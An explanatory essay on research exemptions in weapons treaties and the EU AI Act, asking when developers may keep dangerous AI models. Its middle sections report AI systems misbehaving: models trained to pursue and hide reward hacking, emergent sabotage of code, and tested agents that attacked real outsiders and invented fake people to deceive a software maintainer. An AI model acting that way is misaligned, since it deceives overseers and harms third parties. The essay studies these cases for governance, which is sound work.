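# Research exemptions for keeping dangerous AI capabilities, and how such exemptions are abused

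## What is a research exemption, and why do bans contain them?

A research exemption permits, for research, training, testing or defence, something that a rule otherwise forbids or attaches duties to. Laws and treaties that ban something dangerous usually let somebody keep a little of it. Members of the 1997 Mine Ban Convention have renounced anti-personnel landmines but may keep some to train people to clear minefields. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 lets laboratories grow dangerous germs for vaccine work. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 lets a state own up to a tonne of nerve agents and similar poisons for research, medicine and protection. Exemptions from duties matter for artificial intelligence (AI) because AI law so far bans rather little and mostly sets out what developers must test, document and report.

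Retention means keeping a dangerous item or model in working order instead of destroying it. Retention and exemption often go together, but a state can retain mines without an exemption by missing the deadline for destroying them, and a laboratory can use an exemption to make something new. Much of the dispute over gain-of-function research (experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger properties, such as easier spread) is about making these pathogens, and only later about storing them.

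### Why drafters leave room

People who develop countermeasures, such as vaccines, mine detectors or software patches, need samples of the threat because they generally want to test their defences on the real thing. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* gives this reason for the exceptions in the chemical weapons ban. It lists developing protection against chemical weapons alongside medical and pharmaceutical research, and adds that American forces may keep chemicals for "gaining confidence in chemical defense training and equipment". How many live samples defenders need is open to dispute, and the number can fall. Members of the mine treaty have since agreed to look for alternatives to live mines in training and research where possible, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Article 3* page.

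Exemptions also have a diplomatic purpose, because some states will not sign a treaty without room for manoeuvre. Helfer (2013), in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, likens flexible provisions to insurance policies: a government unsure how burdensome a treaty will be is readier to join if it can adjust its obligations later. But if these provisions are too easy to invoke, members shirk whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and their partners, expecting this, put less effort into complying. Making them too strict may prevent an agreement, or produce one that members break when it becomes more burdensome. Helfer mainly discusses withdrawal and escape clauses, though he also lists exceptions among the flexible tools. Research exemptions are arguably a harder case, because a state that withdraws must normally give notice, often six or twelve months ahead, whereas a state that stretches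 an exemption stays a member and announces nothing.

The landmine negotiations suggest that bargaining is only part of the explanation. The exception for training deminers was already in the first draft, which Austria circulated a few weeks after Canada had called for a treaty (Maslen and Herby, 1998, *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*). It looks less like a concession than like something the drafters thought sensible from the start. The United States later asked for an exception for mines in Korea, but the other delegations refused. The American delegation left the talks after they had turned down its further proposals as well. The Arms Control Association quotes the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, as saying that the states in favour of a ban "were not prepared to pay any price" for American participation. In December 1997, 121 governments came to sign the treaty,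 which kept the training exception, but the United States did not join them.

The European Union wrote a research exemption into its AI Act for different reasons. EU lawmakers explain their aims in passages called recitals. In the one on this exemption, reproduced in AI Act Explorer's *Recital 25*, they cite supporting innovation and respecting freedom of science. Neither aim concerns defence or depends on how dangerous a given model is.

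### The parts of an exemption

Drafters build exemptions from a few parts. A purpose test allows or forbids keeping an item depending on what the holder says it is for. A quantity cap limits how much the holder may keep, either with a number or with a phrase such as "minimum necessary". A drafter can also restrict who may hold the item and for how long, give outsiders a right to review, and require the holder to report. For biological agents, states report through confidence-building measures, which are yearly declarations they agreed to exchange about their biological research and defence programmes. The chemical entries below come from the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* and cover Schedule 1, the treaty's most tightly controlled class. The AI entries describe the EU Act's exclusion for scientific research.

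| | Purpose test | Quantity cap | Who, and for how long | Outside review | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | Developing and teaching mine detection, clearance and destruction | "Minimum number absolutely necessary" | Institutions the state authorises; no end date | Fact-finding missions in case of doubt | Yearly, to the UN |
| Biological agents | Prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes | No number; quantities need a justification | Any holder; no end date | No standing inspectorate | Yearly confidence-building measures |
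| Chemical agents | Research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes | One tonne per state | Mostly state-approved facilities; no end date | On-site inspection and instruments | Yearly, on the past year and the coming one |
| AI models | Sole purpose of scientific research and development | None | Anyone; no end date | None | None |

All four rows have a purpose test and none has an expiry date, but the test sits in different places. A retained landmine is still an anti-personnel mine, which the treaty permits as an exception to its ban. The chemical treaty puts the purpose into the definition of the weapon, so a toxic chemical intended for a permitted use, in a type and quantity consistent with that use, is not a chemical weapon. The same flask can therefore become a weapon if only its owner's intention changes. The AI Act "does not apply" to models developed and put into service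 solely for scientific research, according to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The Act does not require the developer of such a model to record or prove its purpose. Any other AI system that researchers use in their work remains subject to the Act, according to the recital as published by AI Act Explorer.

Quantity caps also vary in how specific and how effective they are. During the mine negotiations, Italy asked for a more specific limit on the number of training mines. Maslen and Herby report that this proved impossible to achieve, so the treaty describes the limit in words instead of giving a number. The chemical treaty sets a cap of one tonne, but that is a great deal of nerve agent and would not restrain anybody much without the treaty's other conditions. The permitted purpose must justify the types and quantities, production happens mainly at a single small facility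 whose reaction vessels may hold no more than 100 litres each, and inspectors check the declared amounts on site.

Even here, the drafters deliberately exempted from declaration and inspection any laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical use. Work for protective purposes is not exempt at any quantity, presumably because defence against a weapon is the permitted activity that most resembles preparing to use one.

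### What it means to keep a dangerous AI capability

A trained AI model is a file containing its weights, the numbers that training adjusted. Developers save copies of this file, called checkpoints, during training. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. The simplest way to retain a model is to leave its file on a disk. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run, it hardly matters whether the developer keeps or deletes its own copy.

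Developers also keep versions of a model that the public never sees. Before release, they train a model to refuse certain requests without removing what it can already do. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick a model into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits new training techniques. A helpful-only model is a version trained to comply with requests, without the refusals built into the released version. Its main use is red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system, or having others do so, to find its dangers before an enemy or accident exposes them. Deleting a helpful-only model has limited effect, because a developer that still has the underlying model can train another.

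In AI, a model organism is a model that researchers deliberately give a bad trait, usually at small scale, so that they can study the trait. The term comes from biology, where it refers to species such as fruit flies and laboratory mice. A small model that lies on cue may be far less dangerous than an ordinary commercial one, but it raises the question of an exemption because someone gave it the defect on purpose.

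Developers may also keep their most capable new models internal for months before release, or never release them. While Astra was still in testing, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out the "Critical" level on its own scale of cyber capability, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Such a model may already be in use inside the company. Internal deployment is the use of an AI model inside the organisation that made it, whether or not it is ever released. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) use a narrower definition, covering only systems available exclusively to the developer, and they expect some of the most advanced systems to remain exclusive for as long as they are in use. They add that an internal version may have different safeguards and permissions from the released one. A purpose test is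 hardest to apply to internal deployment, because a developer can study a model and use it to write software on the same day.

Weights are also only part of a capability. Stix and colleagues count prompts and retrieval databases as parts of an AI system because these strongly influence what it can do. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes Astra as able to hack when given the appropriate tools and access. A model may thus look harmless in a bare test but be dangerous once somebody connects it to the right software. So a developer who deletes the weights but keeps the attack tools, the specialised training data and the best prompts has kept a fair part of the capability and can use it with the next model.

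Quantity is a better measure of danger for mines and chemicals than for AI models. A model is software, so copying it costs next to nothing, and one copy on enough chips can do thousands of jobs at once. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AI systems "infinitely scalable and replicable", though "infinitely" is too strong, because running a large model takes specialised chips and electricity, which are scarce. If a rule allowed a company two copies of a dangerous model, regulators would still know almost nothing about how much danger the company held. Pathogens fall in between. A single vial can seed a large culture, so grams are a poor measure for them too, but growing the culture takes equipment, skill and time.

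Destruction is also harder to verify. Observers can watch a pile of mines explode, but deleting a file doesn't prove that no other copies exist. With AI, most of what observers can still count relates to use: the chips that run the model, the hours they run, and the people with access. The security restrictions that Campus Technology lists for Astra include stricter isolation, encryption of checkpoints and monitoring, all of which also control who can reach the weights and what they do with them.

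### Four kinds of failure

Complaints about research exemptions tend to run together situations that need quite different evidence.

In an open breach, the holder visibly keeps what the rule required it to destroy, without using the exemption. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) reports that Greece and Ukraine still have stockpiles of landmines that they were required to destroy by 2008 and 2010, respectively. The missed deadlines are enough to prove the breach. These stockpiles are separate from the mines that 62 states keep under the training exception.

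Violators can hide a breach behind the exemption by labelling forbidden work as permitted work. The Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme for about two decades after signing the 1972 treaty, partly through a nominally civilian organisation, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it only in 1992. The paperwork in such cases may be in order, so proof usually has to come from an insider or an inspector.

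Drift is the gradual use of an exemption for more material, more time, more people or other purposes than those that justified it. It can happen without anyone lying. For example, one team makes a helpful-only model for one month of red-teaming. A second team borrows it to build a filter, a third finds that it writes security code without refusing, and after a year engineers use it by habit. Each step had a reason, but nobody decided on the overall change. Legal scholars call a closely related process function creep, which Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in the proper activity of a data-processing system. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) emphasizes the lack of a decision, which makes the process difficult to detect or control. To demonstrate drift, a critic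 needs the original written justification and a series of later records to compare with it.

Idle stock is material that the holder keeps but does not use. By the end of the mine treaty's 2024 review conference, nine members had reported the same number of retained mines over multiple years. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention page treats this as a sign that the mines may not be serving their purpose, or that the reports are poor. Idle mines may well exceed the "minimum number absolutely necessary", but they are not evidence that anyone plans to lay them. Instructors blow up retained mines in training, so an unchanged count suggests disuse. Disuse of an AI model would be harder for an outsider to detect, because running a model does not change its weights, and the developer keeps the access logs that would show whether anyone had used it.

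## Why would anyone keep a dangerous AI model?

The best argument for keeping a dangerous model is that somebody else will soon have one like it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the most capable models before and after release. On one of its simulated network attacks, open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by about seven months, according to the technology news site The Decoder. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported a similar gap in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. A defender who has the stronger model today therefore has perhaps half a year to find and repair weaknesses before anyone can download something comparable. That window could be longer, since AISI cautions that its measurements do not predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in ability.

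Defenders may not need the most dangerous version, or may not need it for long. A weaker model may be good enough. A simulation may stand in for the people and machines that a model could harm. The holder can make a copy for one piece of work and delete it afterwards. Outside researchers can use the model on the developer's premises, or over a connection that the developer controls, so that only the developer holds the weights. How well these substitutes work depends a good deal on what the model is for.

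### Finding out what a model can do

Testers generally want a model's safeguards off when they measure how dangerous it is. AISI tested two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards off and published the results on 1 December 2026. AISI measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must work through alone. The newest range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of an invented company doing sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps and that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no weak route planted for models to find, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), so a model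 could succeed only by finding a weakness the builders had missed.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and an unrelated fault cut short the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The widely reported figures of five hours and $50 come from the single best run. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

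Some features of the test made the task easier than a real attack. The network had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders, so the test can't show whether a model would escape notice or keep its access for long. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a misconfiguration also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but they started roughly where an attacker with a foothold would. The result is therefore better evidence that these models can move through a well-defended network than that they can break into one from outside, and AISI plans to test the two separately in its next version. However, the models had no internet access, and AISI regards the result as a floor on their abilities.

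If AISI had left the safeguards on and the model had failed, nobody could have said whether it was unable to find a way in, refused to, or was stopped by a filter. A test with the safeguards on measures the product as customers use it. That is useful to know, and OpenAI tries to measure it by testing how reliably Astra refuses. But anyone who gets a forbidden request through, or steals the weights and runs them without the company's filters, can use the model's underlying ability. OpenAI's "Critical" rating is about that ability, and AISI considers that its results support the rating.

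A weaker model can't replace a stronger one in this kind of work. An evaluator who had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol would have concluded that the network was holding up well. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside testing firm Irregular, also reports a gap between the two models on tasks that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on the easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any in the most difficult class.

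AISI's main testing of GPT-6.2 Astra took four days, from 10 to 13 November by Constantin's dates, and finished before OpenAI released the model. Evaluators do have reasons to test a model again. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting, and better tools may reveal abilities that the first test missed. Those reasons justify restoring the permissive setting for a few days, but it is harder to see how they justify leaving it on between tests.

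### Attacking one's own safeguards

Red-teaming requires an attacker. OpenAI tests its safeguards with automated attackers that it keeps for internal use, and it ran new rounds with the latest of them before releasing GPT-6 Astra. It also tests each model against jailbreaks (tricks for getting past safeguards) that it found in earlier testing periods. A library of old jailbreaks is an easy substitute for a dangerous attacker, but it can only show that known jailbreaks still fail. Developers must repeat this testing for every release, so a developer that deleted its attacker each time would soon have to rebuild it. A developer has less reason to keep an attacker once a better one has replaced it.

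Red-teamers also want to know what a model will do when nobody has asked it to do harm, and simulation can remove much of the danger from these tests. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the testers told the model only to complete a hacking exercise and watched whether it would attack outsiders to do so. They used Petri, a tool in which other language models simulate the network and the people on it, so none of the model's actions affected real systems or people. GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, and its actions included creating fake identities to deceive developers.

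The simulation involved no real victims, but AISI still had to use the real model. It again ran Astra with the filters off to see what the model would attempt if nothing intervened. Another weakness of simulations is that a model may act differently if it treats the scenario as fiction.

### Finding flaws before attackers do

The best evidence for keeping a strong model to develop countermeasures came in July 2026. HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a mathematical method that lets a computer check that a message or website is authentic. Its designers had entered it in a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) competition for schemes that would withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Then Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher at Anthropic, found a much better way to attack it. The cryptography blog post *Some thoughts about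 Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (2026) notes that Anthropic still hadn't released the model at that time.

HAWK relies on the difficulty of working out how two differently described lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, match up. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry would allow an attack if someone could find it efficiently. They did not know whether anyone could do so in HAWK's lattice, but Mythos found such a symmetry there. For the smallest version of HAWK, this cut the expected computation needed to recover a secret key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, but HAWK would now need keys twice as long for the same security, which removes much of what made it attractive.

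The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in usage, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly helped with project management. Several copies of the model worked in parallel, and one dropped the decisive idea as infeasible before another worked out how to use it.

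Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. The designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no software had to change. The benefit was that a weak scheme could not become a standard, though other reviewers might have caught the flaw in time. SIKE, an earlier NIST candidate, turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop.

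An older model probably could not have done the work Mythos did on HAWK, since Anthropic writes that only a year earlier, language models could not analyse even the most basic ciphers. Simulation would add little, because the target is published mathematics and attacking it hurts nobody. Deletion is a more serious option, since the HAWK attack would remain valid if Anthropic erased Mythos. But Anthropic has gone on to audit other schemes, and a company that deleted the model after each finding would have to retrain it at great expense for the next. This is a reason to keep the model while there is more such work to do.

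Access on the developer's premises might even have sped up the research. Mythos also found a faster attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The model took about a week to find the attack, and two Anthropic researchers, neither of them a cryptographer, then spent nearly a month confirming that it was correct. Visiting specialists could presumably have checked it faster.

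The HAWK result came from a model with unusual ability, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that this ability depended on removing refusals. The researchers did meet a different kind of resistance in the AES work. At first the model would not engage with the problem because it judged improvement to be impossible, and they had to encourage it.

Much defensive work is more routine. Over two weeks, AISI staff used a range of leading models to search a test version of their research platform for configuration mistakes. They found and fixed several, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. Defenders can often start jobs like this with models that are already on sale or free to download, which adds little to the existing danger.

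### Building a flawed model on purpose

Researchers who study misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, sometimes need a model with a known defect. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues (2025) gave a model such a defect and then tested whether other people could find it. They first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 quirks of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. For example, reward models supposedly scored recipes higher for including chocolate, whether or not it belonged there. The researchers then trained the model to exploit most of these quirks and to hide that it was doing so. The model also exploited the quirks left out of this second stage of training, which indicates that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

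Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden aim, using methods that included looking inside the model and searching its training data. An ordinary model would have been no use for this experiment, because auditors who find nothing can't tell whether it has no hidden aim or they missed it. Here the organisers knew there was a hidden aim because they had put one in the model.

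MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues (2025) studied how a defect arises. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, they gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real exercises from Anthropic's own training, chosen because they allowed cheating. The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users and to sabotage code, including code for the research project itself, although nobody had trained it to do either. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved on longer tasks with tools.

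The experiment also produced a remedy. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated but did not develop the wider misbehaviour. It is hard to see how anyone could have established this without training both a model that went wrong and one that did not. However, the researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat and picked exercises that allowed it, so they showed that such misbehaviour can arise, but not how often it does in normal development.

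Weaker models are a good substitute in this field, and many researchers already use them. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo, Taylor and colleagues (2025) trained models on narrow sets of bad advice, such as harmful medical advice, and the bad behaviour spread to unrelated subjects. The same thing happened even in a model with half a billion parameters, which fits on a laptop and is far too weak to be a threat. Results from small models may not carry over to large ones, but a laboratory can reasonably check this by repeating a few experiments at a larger scale, without making every model organism large.

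Deletion is also a smaller loss here than in cryptography, because a team that keeps its training data and instructions can make a similar flawed model again, usually for much less than the original model cost. Scientists do have some reason to keep the exact copy, since comparisons between auditing techniques are cleaner when everybody works on the same model. Marks and colleagues reused theirs to compare eight such techniques. This benefit would justify storing a few reference models, preferably weak ones.

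### Letting outsiders in without handing over the model

Outside evaluators can test a model without possessing it. AISI is a trusted testing partner, so a developer can disable its filters for AISI's work and restore them afterwards. OpenAI has a similar arrangement for security professionals. Thesis9 reports that approved users of OpenAI's Daybreak programme get a version of GPT-6.2 with fewer refusals on cybersecurity, and that OpenAI still monitors how they use it.

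How much evaluators can learn depends on their access to the model. In the auditing experiment, the one team that failed could only send the model questions and read its replies, while the three successful teams also had the weights and the training data. One experiment with four teams is weak evidence, but the result makes sense, because information missing from a model's answers may still be found in its weights or training data. Evaluators looking for hidden aims may therefore have to work inside the developer's secure facilities, where they can examine the weights but can't remove them. A remote connection is usually enough to test hacking skill.

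An evaluator who depends on the developer's machines has to trust that the model on them is the one the company uses, and the company can end the access at any time. A government might want its own copy for these reasons. Secure access also replaces only the copies that outsiders would otherwise hold, so it doesn't limit what the developer's own staff do with the model.

### What retention costs

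Outside testing can go wrong even when the tester never holds the weights. In July 2026, to compare two cyber ranges, AISI ran seven models on them a total of 122 times, with internet access on and safety filters off. In 10 of the runs, agents took action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

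Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. They were trying to solve the exercise, and in some runs a faulty prompt had made it appear unsolvable within the rules. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It has since begun building tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

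The same month, ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) described a similar case, in which an OpenAI system trained to probe for digital vulnerabilities hacked another company on its own. AISI now warns that harm may come from capable agents in internal research or privileged-access settings, as well as from people who misuse public models. A research exemption would cover these settings. The accidents show that a legitimate purpose does not protect against a careless setup. They do not show that such testing should stop, since AISI learned of the behaviour by testing.

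Theft would be worse than an accident in one respect, because an owner can stop a run but cannot recall a stolen file. A thief who takes a helpful-only model has no refusals to overcome, and the company's filters and monitoring don't cover the stolen copy because they run on its own servers. The missing refusals matter less if the thief could easily have removed them from the ordinary version. The danger also falls over time, because a thief gains little by stealing an old model once open-weight models have caught up. By then the model has also lost most of its value to defenders.

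Insiders can misuse a model without stealing it. AISI's accident gives some idea of how long that might go unnoticed. The agents began misbehaving on 25 July, and staff discovered it on the 28th, when general security monitoring picked up data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff contained it within an hour. An employee who used a permissive model for private ends, and did so more discreetly, might have gone unnoticed for much longer than three days.

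One organization's dangerous model can also give rivals a reason to keep their own, because they can't see what it is for. Anthropic shared advance copies of its cryptographic findings with US government and industry partners before publishing them. That was a sensible precaution, and harmless because nobody used the scheme. But Anthropic also asks what researchers should do when a model finds a weakness in a system that people rely on. Another government may reasonably suspect that American agencies would hear of the weakness first and could exploit it before anyone repaired it. The obvious protection is a comparable model of its own, which it could call defensive with as much justification as Anthropic.

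## What happened to the landmines kept for training?

Governments can check their suspicions of one another more easily when they all have to publish what they keep. Since the Mine Ban Convention entered into force in 1999, its members have had to publish reports that include the mines they keep for training. The total has fallen considerably, but most of the remaining mines stay in storage from year to year. Finland, which kept more training mines than any other member, has left the treaty and plans to acquire a million new mines.

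### How many is the minimum?

Article 3 of the treaty is an exemption that lets members keep and transfer mines for work on mine detection, clearance and destruction. On a plain reading, an army can use retained mines to teach engineers how to defuse them but not to teach infantry how to lay them. It also can't design a better mine, because the treaty bans developing mines as well as using them. Maslen and Herby noted in 1998 that no earlier treaty of humanitarian law had banned development, and warned that states would have to take great care in their military research programmes to respect the ban.

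The negotiators had figures in mind when they set the cap at "the minimum number absolutely necessary". Canada mentioned about 1,500 mines and the Netherlands 2,000, while Germany spoke of thousands but not tens of thousands. Sekkenes (2002), in *ICBL Intervention on Article 3*, reminded members that the negotiators had meant hundreds or thousands, not tens of thousands, and that members had often repeated this since. Sekkenes spoke for the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), which wanted a strict reading, but the account agrees with Germany's statement.

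Even as an informal understanding, this left states room to keep many mines. ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the campaign's yearly survey of how states carry out the treaty, lists 24 members that keep more than 1,000 mines each. Seven of them had first declared more than 10,000. Namibia declared 9,999, a number that appears to have been chosen to stay below 10,000. Sri Lanka, which joined late, declared 21,153, which is clearly in the "tens of thousands".

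The negotiators also left each state to count its own training mines. Some governments had wanted detailed verification like that in arms control agreements. Others thought a clear rule against mines mattered more, and Germany hosted a meeting of 121 countries on this question alone. According to Maslen and Herby, the International Committee of the Red Cross favoured as much verification as possible but urged states not to let the issue hold up the ban. The resulting treaty has no routine inspections of the stores, so outsiders rely on each state to report how many training mines it has.

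### A smaller stock, and a mostly idle one

Sekkenes counted 38 states that kept mines in early 2002. The number then rose, partly because more states joined the treaty. Landmine Monitor's *Mines Retained for Training and Research (Article 3)* (2020) put it at 65 states, which held 152,048 mines. Five years later ICBL-CMC counted 62 states, whose latest declarations add up to about 110,000 mines. The total fell by more than a quarter, and the number of states holding more than 1,000 mines fell from 33 to 24.

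The figures below, all from ICBL-CMC, show how differently individual holders have behaved.

| State | First declared | Latest declared | Used in 2024 | Last reported use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 16,500 | 15,509 | 82 | 2024 |
| Bangladesh | 15,000 | 12,050 | 0 | 2013 |
| Sri Lanka | 21,153 | 6,121 | 2,304 | 2024 |
| Türkiye | 16,000 | 5,719 | 0 | 2023 |
| Croatia | 17,500 | 3,564 | 72 | 2024 |
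| Yemen | 4,000 | 3,760 | 0 | 2008 |
| Canada | 1,781 | 1,474 | 1 | 2024 |
| Cambodia | 2,035 | 1,056 | 408 | 2024 |

In 2024 members reported using up 4,786 mines, about 4% of what they held. This total overstates how many were used for training, since it includes 511 mines that Angola got rid of because the weather had left them in poor condition. Sri Lanka accounted for almost half of the total and the Czech Republic for another fifth. Besides these three countries and Cambodia, 18 states reported using any mines, and together they used 584, or about 32 each.

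Bangladesh is the clearest case of idle stock. It initially declared 15,000 mines, had used 2,950 by 2013, and has not reported using any since. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Status of implementation of the Convention by States Parties, Progress Report 2024-2025* (2025) confirms that it still keeps 12,050 and used none for permitted purposes in 2024. Its stock is about eight times the figure Canada had mentioned in the negotiations. It is hard to see how a country can absolutely need that many mines for training that has used up none in eleven years.

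Still, nothing in this record suggests that Bangladesh has laid the mines, sold them or trained troops to use them as weapons, and it has declared them openly. Critics can fairly accuse it of ignoring the cap. ICBL-CMC goes a little further, arguing that keeping mines for long periods without permitted use could amount to stockpiling, which the treaty forbids. But the treaty does not specify how long is too long or who decides. Since each holder judges how many mines it needs, Bangladesh has never had to justify keeping all 12,050. A rule on dangerous AI models that used the phrase "minimum necessary" would have the same problem unless someone other than the developer made the final decision.

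Some of the other large stocks are known only from old figures. Djibouti's figure dates from 2004, Kenya's from 2007, Tanzania's from 2008, Namibia's from 2009 and Venezuela's from 2011. Together these five countries account for some 12,300 mines, more than a tenth of the world total, and nobody outside their governments can say whether the mines are still there. Tanzania's record is also odd because its last declaration, of 1,780 mines, was higher than its first, of 1,146.

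Greece and Ukraine have failed to destroy 3.6 million mines, but this account excludes them because neither state calls them training material. Greece separately keeps 5,497 mines under Article 3, and used ten of them in 2024. The overdue stockpiles are more than thirty times larger than all the mines retained under the exemption, so including them would greatly exaggerate its abuse.

### Why the official count is lower

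The convention's own progress report lists 58 holders in 2025, four fewer than ICBL-CMC. It omits six countries that ICBL-CMC includes (Cambodia, Guinea-Bissau, South Sudan, Sudan, Suriname and Tajikistan) and includes two that ICBL-CMC omits (Cameroon and Iraq).

Cambodia told the other members that the mines it keeps do not meet the treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine, presumably because they can no longer explode when somebody steps on them. ICBL-CMC still lists 1,056 Cambodian mines. It also notes that at least 13 members report mines without fuzes or explosives, which are technically no longer mines and need not be reported. The remaining mismatches probably arise because the two bodies rely on different declarations.

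Choosing 58 or 62 makes little difference to the total number of mines, because the six states that only ICBL-CMC counts hold fewer than 1,400, just over 1% of the total. Three quarters of those are Cambodia's. Old figures from Venezuela or Djibouti are a much larger source of error.

### Can deminers train without live mines?

The campaigners have argued for more than twenty years that nobody needs live mines for training. Sekkenes worked for Norwegian People's Aid, which clears mines, so the argument came from people with some experience of the job. Norway's government, which had hosted the conference that adopted the treaty, raised a different concern in 2010. It worried about states that keep thousands of live mines and use none, and warned that retention could become a "de facto exception" to the ban. One can share that concern and still accept that some live mines are useful for training.

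The practice of other members gives the campaigners a good deal of support. A hundred of them keep no live mines under Article 3, including 45 that once had mines. Australia and the United Kingdom report inert mines but are on neither list of holders, so they seem to manage without live ones. Countries with minefields manage too. Colombia and Thailand still have land to clear and are on neither list. Angola gave up its last training mines in 2024, the same year its deminers destroyed 5,636 mines in the field.

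These examples are less conclusive than they look. Deminers in a heavily mined country can train on the live mines they find every week and have to destroy anyway, but a country that has no minefields and sends engineers abroad doesn't have that option. The need for live mines also depends on the type of work. Trainees can learn to recognise and uncover mines using disarmed ones, but an inert mine can't be used to test whether a boot protects the wearer's foot.

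States that keep live mines have defended them along these lines. Canada, for example, has told other members that it uses them to test whether suits, boots and shields protect deminers, and to teach soldiers to defuse real mines. This is a sound reason to keep some live mines, but it does not explain why Canada kept 1,474 when it used only one in 2024. The Netherlands and Germany, which talked of keeping thousands during the negotiations, each used more than thirty in 2024 but now keep only 170 and 81.

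Together, the members have moved some way towards the campaigners' position by promising to look for alternatives to live mines, but only where possible. France moved slightly the other way in 2024, when it acquired four more mines for training. France declared the mines, and so few pose little threat, but the acquisition shows that a state can use Article 3 to add to its stock as well as reduce it.

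The countries that use the most retained mines provide the best case for keeping the exemption. Sri Lanka and Cambodia both have minefields to clear, and together they reported using more than 2,700 retained mines in 2024. If the figures reflect real training, a flat ban on retention would have hindered that training. A limit tied to recent use would have affected the two countries little, but it would have forced Bangladesh to destroy almost all of its retained mines.

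### What the reports achieved

Each member must report to the UN within 180 days of the treaty taking effect for it, and then by 30 April every year. Members have strengthened this duty several times. At their 2019 review conference in Oslo, they promised to check every year that their retained mines did not exceed the minimum, destroy any excess, and report on the use of the rest. In 2024, at Siem Reap in Cambodia, they renewed the promise and added that states should also report planned use. This is useful because a state that expects to use 50 mines next year would struggle to justify keeping 5,000.

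Under Action 47, another commitment from Siem Reap, the president of the treaty, together with the relevant committee, is to "assist and engage with" any member that submits no information for two years running. The action involves no penalty. ICBL-CMC reports that some people call it an early warning mechanism.

Missing reports are a large problem. According to the convention's progress report, only 79 of the 163 members that owed a yearly report in 2025 had submitted one. Comparing the lists in that report shows that 36 of the 58 members holding mines filed, or 62%, against 41% of the other members. This is the reverse of what one would expect if most holders were hiding something. The 22 holders that did not file have about 26,000 mines by their last known figures, roughly a quarter of the total. From September 2025, faults in the UN's online database also kept the public from reading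 the reports for 2024 that states had filed.

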